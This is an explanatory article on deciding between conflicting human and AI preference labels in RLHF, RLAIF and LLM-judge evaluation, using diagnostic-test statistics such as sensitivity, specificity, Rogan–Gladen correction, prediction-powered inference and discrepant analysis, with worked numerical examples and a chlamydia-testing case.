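# Deciding Which Label Is Right When AI Feedback and Human Labels Conflict

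## Human labels, AI labels and tests without a perfect reference

Developers train language models partly on judgments of the models' own outputs. A labeler marks the better of two answers, or marks a single answer as harmful or harmless, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that are rated well. People originally did all of this labeling. A second language model now does much of it, and its labels often differ from human labels of the same text. Developers then have to decide which label to treat as correct, and neither labeler is reliable enough to settle the matter alone. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, because many diagnostic tests have no error-free test to check them against.

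### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide it into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers that people have written. They then show annotators a prompt with two candidate answers and ask which is better. Finally, they use those choices to train the model further. Comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, an annotator compared two answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One answer named Jacob Zuma, while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second, and that recorded choice is a *preference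 label*.

People cannot grade every output a model produces during training, so developers use the labels to build a *reward model* that can. This is typically a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the usual formula, the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Only the gap between scores matters, so equal scores always give 50 percent and a lead of two points always gives about 88 percent. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model from the first stage.

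*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses the same method but has an AI model make the comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI*. They used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. For each AI comparison, the *AI labeler* (the model doing the judging) saw a conversation, two responses and one of 16 written principles drawn at random, and answered a multiple-choice question about which response fitted the principle better. The researchers kept the probability the model gave each option, so a label could be 60–40 instead of recording only the preferred response. They then trained one reward model on both sets of comparisons. People and the AI labeler answered different questions about different items, so the training data contained no conflicts between them.

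Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) removed that division in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took datasets that people had already labeled for summary quality, helpfulness and harmlessness, had Google's PaLM 2 model label pairs from the same data, and trained one model on each set of labels. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also tried training without a reward model, by having the AI labeler score each output from 1 to 10 during training. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers now use AI feedback both to replace and to supplement human labels, and the technique has spread to evaluation, where researchers call the AI labeler an *LLM judge*.

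### How often the labelers agree

Two careful people disagree on roughly one comparison in four, even when researchers work to prevent it. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), researchers gave hired labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of comparisons between summaries, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI had already screened those labelers for agreement with its own researchers.

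The early RLAIF papers reported similar agreement rates for AI labelers. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on comparisons that the research team had written and ranked itself. Models had scored above 90 percent on an older set of 221, so the team added 217 harder ones. Lee and colleagues instead used labels from ordinary human annotators, and their best prompts matched the human label on 78.0 percent of summary pairs, 69.1 percent of helpfulness pairs and 72.1 percent of harmlessness pairs. They compared the 78 percent with the 73 to 77 percent agreement that Stiennon's team had found among people, and concluded that the AI labeler was doing well. This comparison somewhat favors the AI labeler, because Lee's team had kept only summary pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, which removed many of the close calls on which a second person would have disagreed too.

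Newer models have not closed the gap. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on pairs from 17 public datasets. On average, the judges matched the reference label 66.5 percent of the time, and about 63.5 percent on the 11 datasets whose labels record preferences (nine labeled by people and two by AI models). The best judge, Kimi K3, reached 72.7 percent on the pooled test pairs. The average includes some very small models, and none of the 21 comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, so stronger labelers may well do better. The judges agreed with one another on 74.0 percent of pairs, more often than they agreed with the labels. That could mean that the labels are noisy or that the judges share biases.

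Agreement is higher on narrower tasks. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports that, in dialogues about dementia care, AI-derived preferences matched the majority of three annotators on 81.3 percent of 400 pairs. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had an AI judge and six people decide whether a response broke a specific rule. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7 percent of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time, though on only 90 items. Agreement also depends heavily on which items are selected. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) collected preference labels from three AI judges for a grammar-correction model and checked a sample against four people. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it on 77.4 percent of pairs when the three judges agreed and 57.9 percent when they split.

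These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. Suppose two labelers choosing between two options are each right 85 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (72.25 percent) or both are wrong (2.25 percent), for a total of 74.5 percent. A perfect labeler and one that is right 74.5 percent of the time would also agree 74.5 percent of the time.

### The test under study and the reference standard

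Diagnostic medicine has terms for distinguishing these cases. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) sets them out in a review of 209 articles. The *test under study* (also called the index test) is the one whose accuracy researchers want to know. The *reference standard* is the benchmark they compare it with, usually the best test available. A *gold standard* is a reference standard that makes no errors. For many diseases, no such test exists, or it is too invasive or expensive to give to everyone.

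In an invented case where the truth is known, an AI labeler reads 1,000 answers and flags those it judges to contain a false claim. Answers that actually contain one are "positive."

| | Contains a false claim | Contains no false claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labeler flags it | 60 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 105 |
| AI labeler passes it | 40 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 895 |
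| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive items that the labeler marks positive, here 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative items that it marks negative, here 855 out of 900, or 95 percent. The false-positive rate is the remaining 5 percent. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that are truly positive, here 10 percent. Accuracy is (60 + 855) / 1,000 = 91.5 percent, only slightly better than the 90 percent that a labeler would score by never flagging anything. Accuracy also changes with prevalence, even when the labeler's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If half of the answers contained a false claim, this labeler's accuracy would drop to 77.5 percent.

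Yes-or-no labels therefore need both figures, as results from current AI judges show. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had models check each other's answers to exam questions with an answer key. On questions with images, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged 70.0 percent of answers correctly. It accepted 84.4 percent of the right answers but also 40.2 percent of the wrong ones. If the same judge checked a weak model that is usually wrong, its accuracy would be close to 60 percent. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports similar leniency in GPT-5.4, with a false-positive rate of 0.43 against human votes. After the researchers added one sentence to the prompt asking for conservative judgments, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

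Studies of labeling almost always treat the AI labeler as the test and the human label as the reference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explicitly takes the human verdict as the true label and defines the AI judge's sensitivity and specificity against it. Lee and colleagues did the same for comparisons, giving their labeler a 1 when it matched the annotator and a 0 otherwise. Treating an imperfect reference as perfect distorts the measured error rates, sometimes badly. On some items, two people can also legitimately prefer different answers, so no single label is the true one.

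Most methods for handling an imperfect reference assume *conditional independence*, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one labeler's error carries no information about the other's. In symbols, with A for the AI label, H for the human label and Z for the truth, P(A, H | Z) = P(A | Z) × P(H | Z). Two good labelers can still agree often because both track the truth, since the assumption restricts only how their mistakes relate. In the table, the AI labeler misses 40 percent of the false claims. If a human reader misses 20 percent of them, conditional independence predicts that both will miss 8 of the 100. If both instead miss 18, because they mistake the same fluent inventions for truth, the assumption has failed. Choi and colleagues show that when the assumption holds and the human error rates are known, one can calculate the AI judge's real error rates from human–AI agreement.

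### Why comparisons can get by with one figure

A comparison between two answers has no natural positive, but we can call a pair positive when the first answer is truly the better one. If the developer shuffles the order at random, the prevalence of positive pairs is one half, whatever the answers are like. Sensitivity is then the labeler's success rate on pairs whose first answer is better, and specificity is its success rate on pairs whose second answer is better. If the labeler has no *position bias*, meaning that it picks the same answer when their order is swapped, these rates must be equal, because the two groups of pairs differ only in the order of the answers. With c for the common rate, accuracy is ½c + ½c = c.

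Real labelers violate the condition to very different degrees. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to their AI labelers in both orders. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times on 18 percent of pairs, mostly the first position. The smallest did so on 56 percent, nearly always the second. Such a bias distorts win rates when the order is not random. If a labeler has 90 percent sensitivity and 60 percent specificity, and a developer always places the new model's answer first, a new model that truly wins half of its comparisons will appear to win 65 percent of them. Lee's team averaged the labeler's probabilities over both orders. This makes the final label symmetric by construction, but it cannot recover a real preference on pairs where position alone determined the label.

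Shuffling protects only against position bias. A labeler that favors long answers can have a stable accuracy figure and still fail systematically when the shorter answer is better. In the pairs that Cao and colleagues drew from the RM-Bench benchmark, the longer response was correct only 3.8 percent of the time. The average judge's 65 percent accuracy on those pairs therefore measures how well judges recognize a good plain answer beside a worse elaborate one, and hardly measures how well they recognize a good elaborate answer beside a worse plain one.

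### Two decisions behind the words "ground truth"

People who ask for the ground truth may want either of two things. They may need a label for one particular item, say the South African question, before it goes into a training set. Or they may need to know how accurate a labeler is over thousands of items, in order to decide whether to keep paying for it. It is possible to have one without the other. Choi and colleagues use a standard correction from medical screening:

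true share of positives = (share marked positive − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the table above, the formula gives (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is exactly the true prevalence, but it doesn't correct any of the 85 mislabeled answers. Conversely, a senior reviewer can rule on every disputed item and give each a usable label without learning how often the human and the AI labeler were both wrong on the items they agreed on.

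Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe four main methods for situations with several imperfect tests and no gold standard. *Discrepant analysis* sends only the items on which two tests disagree to a third test, the *resolver*, and accepts the rest as correct. A *composite reference* combines several imperfect tests under a rule fixed in advance, such as counting a patient as ill if any test is positive. An *adjudication panel* is a group of experts who review the evidence on each case and decide its label. *Latent-class analysis* estimates the unobserved true answer and each test's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the tests.

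## What happens when the human label is taken as the truth

The simplest way to settle a conflict between a human and an AI labeler is to always count the human as right. Researchers do this whenever they report an AI labeler's agreement with people as its accuracy. This does little harm if people are almost always right, but if they are wrong on a quarter of the items, a worse labeler can score higher than a better one.

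### Agreement with a fallible human

Take comparisons between two answers, one of which is truly better. The AI labeler picks the better one with probability a, the human with probability h, and their errors are conditionally independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

If the human is right on 75 percent of pairs, the AI labeler is right on 95 percent, and their errors are independent, they agree on 72.5 percent of pairs (71.25 percent where both are right and 1.25 percent where both are wrong). An AI labeler that copies every human error agrees with the human on 100 percent of pairs but is right on only 75 percent, so a developer who chooses between the two labelers by their agreement with the human will choose the less accurate one.

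Agreement also rises slowly as the AI labeler improves. Each extra point of AI accuracy adds only 2h − 1 points of agreement, where h is human accuracy. If people are right 75 percent of the time, that is half a point. A labeler that improves from 85 to 95 percent accuracy moves from 67.5 to 72.5 percent agreement, and a perfect one would reach 75 percent. As long as errors are independent, no labeler can agree with people more often than people are right. If agreement is higher than that, the AI labeler is repeating some human mistakes.

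The rate at which people agree with each other is a fairer benchmark for an AI labeler's agreement with people than 100 percent. Two people who are each right 75 percent of the time, with independent errors, agree on 62.5 percent of pairs, so the AI labeler's 72.5 percent looks good by comparison. If a is the AI labeler's accuracy and h is each person's, the gap equals (a − h)(2h − 1), which is positive whenever the AI labeler is more accurate than people and people beat a coin flip. Lee and colleagues compare their labeler's agreement rate with the rate among people for this reason. But the copying labeler also beats 62.5 percent, so the comparison is reliable only if errors are independent.

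### Who is right when the two disagree

With two options, exactly one labeler is right on each disagreement. The AI labeler is right and the human wrong with probability a(1 − h), and the reverse happens with probability h(1 − a). Hence:

P(AI right, given disagreement) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If the AI is 95 percent accurate, the human is 75 percent accurate, and their errors are independent, always using the human label would mislabel 86 percent of the disputed pairs (0.2375 / 0.275). If the AI is 85 percent accurate instead, the figure is 65 percent.

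To use the formula, a developer has to know both accuracies, which can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone. An AI labeler at 95 percent accuracy and a human at 75 percent would agree 72.5 percent of the time, but so would an AI labeler at 75 percent and a human at 95 percent. In the second case, the AI labeler is right on only 14 percent of disagreements. Someone has to measure a and h against a better source than either labeler, using the same kind of item as the ones in dispute. Average accuracy on easy factual questions is weak evidence of accuracy in disputes over medical advice.

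The formula also assumes that the labelers' errors are independent, but a variant does not. If d is the share of pairs on which the labelers disagree, the AI labeler is right on ½ + (a − h) / 2d of those pairs. With an accuracy gap (a − h) of 20 points and disagreement (d) of 27.5 percent, the result is again 86 percent. If shared errors cut disagreement to 22 percent while both accuracies stay the same, the result rises to 95 percent. It rises because the labelers agree on the pairs they both get wrong, so the same accuracy gap comes from fewer disputed pairs.

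For yes-or-no labels, which label is more likely to be right also depends on who raised the flag, and a single rule such as "trust the AI" or "trust the human" ignores that. In the earlier example, 10 percent of answers contain a false claim, and the AI labeler catches 60 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound answers. Suppose a human reader catches 80 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the AI labeler is right in about 57 percent of all disagreements, but it is right only 23 percent of the time when only the AI flags the answer and 73 percent of the time when only the human does. Whichever labeler passes the answer is usually correct because false claims are rare.

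### Error rates measured against an imperfect reference

The same mistakes distort the sensitivity and specificity that researchers report. The *apparent sensitivity* of an AI labeler is the share of human-flagged items that it also flags. Write Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, with subscripts A for the AI labeler and H for the human, and π for prevalence. Under conditional independence:

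apparent sensitivity = [π × Se_A × Se_H + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_A)(1 − Sp_H)] / [π × Se_H + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_H)]

When the human label is taken as the truth, the AI labeler's apparent sensitivity is the share of human-flagged items that it also flags. In the example, the human flags 80 real false claims and 90 sound answers per 1,000. The AI labeler flags 60 percent of the 80 false claims (48) and 5 percent of the 90 sound answers (4.5). Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 52.5 / 170, or 31 percent, about half its true sensitivity of 60 percent. Apparent specificity is calculated the same way from the items the human passes.

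| Labeler scored against the human reader | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI labeler in the example | 60% | 31% | 95% | 94% |
| A perfect labeler | 100% | 47% | 100% | 98% |
| An exact copy of the human | 80% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Specificity barely changes for the first two labelers because true negatives far outnumber the human's misses. Sensitivity drops sharply because over half of the human's flags are false alarms.

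The formula applies whichever labeler is human, and radiologists have begun to face the same problem with AI labels as the reference. To check a diagnostic model on thousands of scans, hospitals can have a language model extract a label for each scan from its written report. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of using such labels as the reference. They generated 10,000 artificial cases and varied the language model's sensitivity and specificity between 90 and 100 percent. At 10 percent prevalence, a language model with perfect sensitivity and 90 percent specificity made a flawless diagnostic model appear to have a sensitivity of about 53 percent. (The abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95 percent, where the formula yields 69 percent.) At 90 percent prevalence, a language model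 that missed 10 percent of positives lowered a flawless model's apparent specificity to about 53 percent.

In the simulation, a diagnostic model's apparent sensitivity also depends heavily on how much its errors overlap with those of the language model that labels the reference. Chavoshi and colleagues took a diagnostic model with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity, and a language model with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, again at 10 percent prevalence. The diagnostic model's apparent sensitivity was 63 percent with the least possible overlap, 65 percent with independent errors, and 100 percent with the most possible overlap. So a reference that shares this model's errors can make it look slightly better than it is, while one with independent errors makes it look far worse. For rare findings, Chavoshi and colleagues recommend writing prompts that favor specificity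 over sensitivity, because the language model's false positives cause most of the distortion.

### Correcting the AI labeler's count

Much of the statistical work on AI judges takes human labels as the truth and studies how to correct the judge's scores. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge that agrees with the truth on a share r of items can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 85 percent agreement, the error can reach 15 points per model, so agreement alone guarantees the correct ranking of two models only if they are more than 30 points apart. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B, which answers 79 percent of the questions in the MMLU exam benchmark correctly, to grade ten leading models of 2024, the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

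The classic repair is the screening correction from the false-claims example. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978, and statisticians call it the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*. In practice nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance, so evaluators have to estimate them. The example below uses invented counts to show the procedure, and "positive" now means that an answer is correct.

1. People label 200 answers. They accept 100 and reject 100. This is the *calibration set*.
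2. The AI judge labels the same answers. It accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 30 of the 100 bad ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.90 and its false-positive rate 0.30.
3. The judge labels a much larger set that no human has seen and accepts 60 percent of it.
4. The corrected share of good answers is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50 percent.

The last step works because a judge with these error rates accepts 90 percent of the good answers and 30 percent of the bad ones. If the true share of good answers is θ, the raw score is 0.3 + 0.6θ, and the formula solves for θ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses these same error rates to show that raw scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. A model that is right half the time scores 60 percent and one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 84 percent, so a 40-point gap shrinks to 24. The two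 kinds of error cancel only for a model that is right 75 percent of the time.

The correction can matter a lot when positives are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, and estimated the judge's sensitivity at 87.1 percent and its specificity at 96.8 percent. In the raw counts, pairs that included a human reviewer matched 5 to 8 percent of the time, and pairs of AI reviewers matched about 20 percent of the time. The correction lowers a raw rate of 6 percent to about 3 percent, because roughly half of those matches would be false alarms. It changed the estimate for pairs of AI reviewers by less than a percentage point.

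The correction can also go badly wrong. Its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is known as *Youden's J*. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge, and as it shrinks, any error in the estimated sensitivity or specificity has a larger effect on the corrected rate. Small calibration sets make the problem worse. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For one catalog, the specificity estimate rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result, which seems right.

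Reusing one calibration set for several models is more dangerous because the result can look sensible. It saves labeling, since people label one model's answers instead of every model's, but it is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Uncorrected scores put Gemma 13 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen estimate with shared calibration was even further off, putting Gemma 33 points behind, and its 95 percent interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, excluded the true difference.

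Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, along with the difference between them, before trusting any corrected comparison. That would have exposed the problem in the biology case but not in the mathematics questions, where J looked similar for both models and shared calibration still showed Gemma trailing by 9 points when the models were really tied. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses a maximum-likelihood method that can let the judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs.

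### How many human labels an AI judge can save

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) measures the judge's average bias directly, without estimating its error rates. In the example, the judge accepted 120 of the 200 calibration answers and people accepted 100, so the judge's acceptance rate is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from its 60 percent on the large set again gives 50 percent. PPI++, a refinement, starts from the human average and adds only part of the adjustment suggested by the AI labels. That part is smaller when the AI labels track the human labels less closely, and if they don't track them at all, the estimate is just the human average.

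These methods all aim at the same number but differ in precision. For the example's error rates, 200 human labels and an unlimited supply of AI labels, the standard large-sample formulas give:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Average the 200 human labels and ignore the judge | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.9 points |
| PPI | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than using no judge, because it uses the human labels to estimate two error rates and then divides by 0.6. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that PPI has a strictly smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen when the calibration set is a random sample of the items under evaluation.

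Rogan–Gladen works better than PPI when the mix of right and wrong answers changes. Suppose the evaluator calibrates on a model that is right half the time and then scores one that is right 90 percent of the time. The judge accepts 84 percent of the new model's answers. PPI subtracts the old 10-point bias and reports 74 percent, while Rogan–Gladen computes (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60 and reports 90 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues for Rogan–Gladen for this reason. The argument is sound if the judge's error rates carry over to the new model, but Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption is risky, so it is safer to collect fresh human labels for each model.

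Relying on fresh human labels also limits the saving. Dorner and colleagues showed that the limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With the best unbiased method, each human label is worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. In the example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels give the same precision as 320 would alone. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model under evaluation. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many AI labels the evaluator uses.

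Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge is also wrong on 100. At best, the judge catches all of the model's errors, and its own mistakes are all rejections of correct answers. Half of its rejections are then false alarms. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and each human label gives as much information as 1.8 labels would without the judge. If the judge missed some of the model's errors, the gain would be smaller. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge more than halved the number of human labels needed only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones.

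In 2026, Choi and colleagues also found that AI judges rarely reduce the number of human labels needed. They had eight models judge one another's exam answers and compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate each judge with the number needed to check the answers directly. They used a Rogan–Gladen correction and assumed an ideal choice of calibration items. The judge saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on questions with images. The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, and direct checking needed 1.45 times as many labels as calibrating the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84 percent accuracy, but calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. PPI++ would avoid such losses because it can give a poor judge no weight, but Dorner's ceiling still applies.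 Developers most want to evaluate the newest models, for which a better judge is rarely available.

### Human error passes through the correction

All of these estimators adjust the AI judge's score toward what people would have said. Chen and colleagues define their target as the average human label, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that people either agree or have settled their differences by a fixed protocol. If the human labels are wrong, the corrected score will include their errors.

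Suppose a model is right on 60 percent of questions. Human graders accept 95 percent of its right answers, but fluent writing leads them to accept 30 percent of its wrong ones. Overall, they accept 0.57 + 0.12 = 69 percent of its answers. A perfect AI judge would accept exactly 60 percent. Compared with the human labels in the calibration set, that judge appears to be 9 points too low, so PPI and Rogan–Gladen both adjust the estimate to 69 percent. More calibration data narrows the error bar but doesn't remove the 9-point error.

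Choi and colleagues work through this problem in an appendix on imperfect human verification. Error rates calibrated on noisy human labels, they point out, describe the judge's agreement with the annotator and not its correctness. If the human error rates are known and the errors are conditionally independent, the damage is reversible. In the example, the judge and the human both accept 57 percent of answers, and the judge alone accepts another 3 percent. Let x be the share of all answers that are right and accepted by the judge, and y the share that are wrong and accepted by the judge. Then:

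0.95x + 0.30y = 0.57

0.05x + 0.70y = 0.03

The solution is x = 0.60 and y = 0, which means the AI judge accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. The errors counted against it were therefore the human's.

However, it needs the human's 0.95 and 0.30 as inputs. Choi and colleagues suggest estimating them from a set of items whose labels experts have settled. They note that uncertainty in those estimates limits how small the final error bar can get, however many ordinary human labels are collected. Without such a set, one human label per item is generally not enough to determine the model's true accuracy. Repeated labels can help, and latent-class models try to estimate everyone's error rates from them without any reference labels.

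### Testing whether an AI labeler can replace a person

A team with no better reference than human labels can ask the easier question of whether another human annotator would have done any better than the AI. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a formal procedure for answering it, which requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

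The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the AI label and that person's label match the remaining annotators' labels on each item. A statistical test then checks whether the AI labeler does at least as well as that person, less an allowance called ε for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. At 0.2, the share of items on which the AI labeler does worse than the person can exceed the share on which it does better by up to 20 percentage points. The AI labeler passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests at once.

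Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets that ranged from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of the ten. With four worked examples added to the prompt, at least one also passed on a ninth, in which experts rated summaries. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. That task is the closest of the ten to preference labeling for RLHF. GPT-4o matched the majority there on 68 percent of items but beat none of the three experts, even with the 20-point allowance. These models are old, and current ones might pass.

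Whether a model passes depends heavily on the allowance, ε. With ε below 0.05, every model failed on every dataset except one, and above 0.3 nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset. A pass therefore supports the practical decision that hiring one more annotator of the same kind isn't worth the money. It doesn't show that the AI labeler is as accurate as a person.

The test also rewards agreement with the annotators rather than accuracy itself. Calderon and colleagues prove that a labeler gets the best possible score on categorical labels by always repeating the majority vote. With three annotators who are each right 75 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right on 84 percent of two-option items. A labeler that copies it scores a perfect 1.00 on their measure of advantage over a random annotator. An independent labeler that is right 95 percent of the time scores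 0.96, because it loses whenever it contradicts all three people, even when it is right and they are wrong. It would still pass easily, so the test can identify a good labeler when human errors are independent. But when the annotators share a misconception, a labeler with the same misconception has an advantage.

An AI labeler can also pass without matching human ratings closely when one label is much more common than the others. In the dataset of summaries, the human majority gave the top score for consistency 89 percent of the time. Mistral 7B passed on consistency largely because it gave top scores at a similar rate, although its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight to prevent this. They also warn that a team could pick weak annotators to make its AI labeler look good, and ask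 researchers to publish how well the annotators agreed with one another.

Calderon and colleagues describe two variants that come closer to testing accuracy. In one, the AI labeler competes with non-experts to match a single trusted expert. In the other, it competes with people to match an answer key, with ε set to zero. Both require labels better than the annotators' own, at least on a sample of items.

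## Rechecking only the disagreements

In discrepant analysis, an expert resolver rules only on the items where two labelers disagree. The evaluator then recalculates each labeler's accuracy against the updated labels.

Suppose an AI labeler and a human each label the same 2,000 pairs of answers. The AI is right on 85 percent of them, the human is right on 75 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 650 pairs. If an expert who is always right rechecks those 650, the wrong labels in the human-labeled set fall from 500 to 75. Rechecking 650 pairs at random would fix only about 163 of the 500. Discrepant analysis is therefore a very efficient way to clean up a training set. But if the evaluator then recalculates accuracy against the corrected labels, the results will be too high for both labelers, because both are wrong on the 75 pairs that are still mislabeled and the calculation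 counts those pairs as successes.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

According to *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998), microbiologists have used the method since at least 1984. Chlamydia testing shows why it became popular. The usual reference standard was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a specimen. Culture almost never gives a false positive, but it misses some infections. Newer tests that amplify the bacterium's DNA seemed able to find these infections, but studies that treated culture as the truth counted them as false positives. Rechecking the disputed specimens with another test looked like a fair way to credit the new tests.

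Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, argued that discrepant analysis overestimates sensitivity and specificity, even when the resolver is perfect, and that nobody should use it to evaluate a test. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, partly defended the method by comparing its bias with that of culture alone under conditions typical of chlamydia studies. Discrepant analysis had a small bias for specificity, generally smaller than culture's.

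For sensitivity, the answer depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100 percent or slightly lower. In the version studied, laboratories retest only the specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture, so a false positive from culture stands and counts as an infection that the new test missed. If 100 of 1,000 people are infected, a culture with 99 percent specificity wrongly counts 9 uninfected people as infected.

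The earlier example of false claims in AI answers partly supports both sides. The AI labeler's true sensitivity is 60 percent, but it measures 31 percent when the human labels are treated as the truth. If a perfect resolver rules on the 170 disagreements in every 1,000 answers, the estimate becomes 67 percent, which is too high, as Hadgu warned, but much closer to the true value. If both labelers miss 18 of the same 100 false claims, instead of the 8 expected if their errors were independent, the estimate rises to 75 percent.

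### One set of specimens, three sensitivities

Alonzo and Pepe used data that Wu and colleagues published in 1991 on 324 specimens from two clinics in China and Taiwan. Wu and colleagues compared an enzyme immunoassay (EIA), which detects proteins from the bacterium, with culture as the reference. PCR, a DNA-amplification test, resolved the disagreements between them.

EIA and culture agreed on 314 specimens, 20 positive and 294 negative. Only EIA was positive on 7 others, and only culture on 3. PCR confirmed infection in 4 of the 7 and 2 of the 3. Discrepant analysis retests only these 10 disagreements, but Wu's team had also run PCR on the 294 specimens that were negative on both tests and found 2 infections.

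| Reference standard | Infected specimens | Sensitivity of EIA | Specificity of EIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 23 | 20/23 = 87.0% | 294/301 = 97.7% |
| Discrepant analysis | 26 | 24/26 = 92.3% | 295/298 = 99.0% |
| Positive on culture or PCR | 29 | 24/29 = 82.8% | 292/295 = 99.0% |

The last row uses a composite reference, the method Alonzo and Pepe recommend. Most of the drop from 92.3 to 82.8 percent comes from the two infections that EIA and culture both missed, which alone would lower the figure to 85.7 percent. The rest comes from a difference in the rules. The composite counts a culture-positive specimen as infected even when PCR is negative, and there was one such specimen. With fewer than 30 infections, each sensitivity has a standard error of 5 to 7 points, so these data illustrate how the bias arises but give only a rough estimate of its size.

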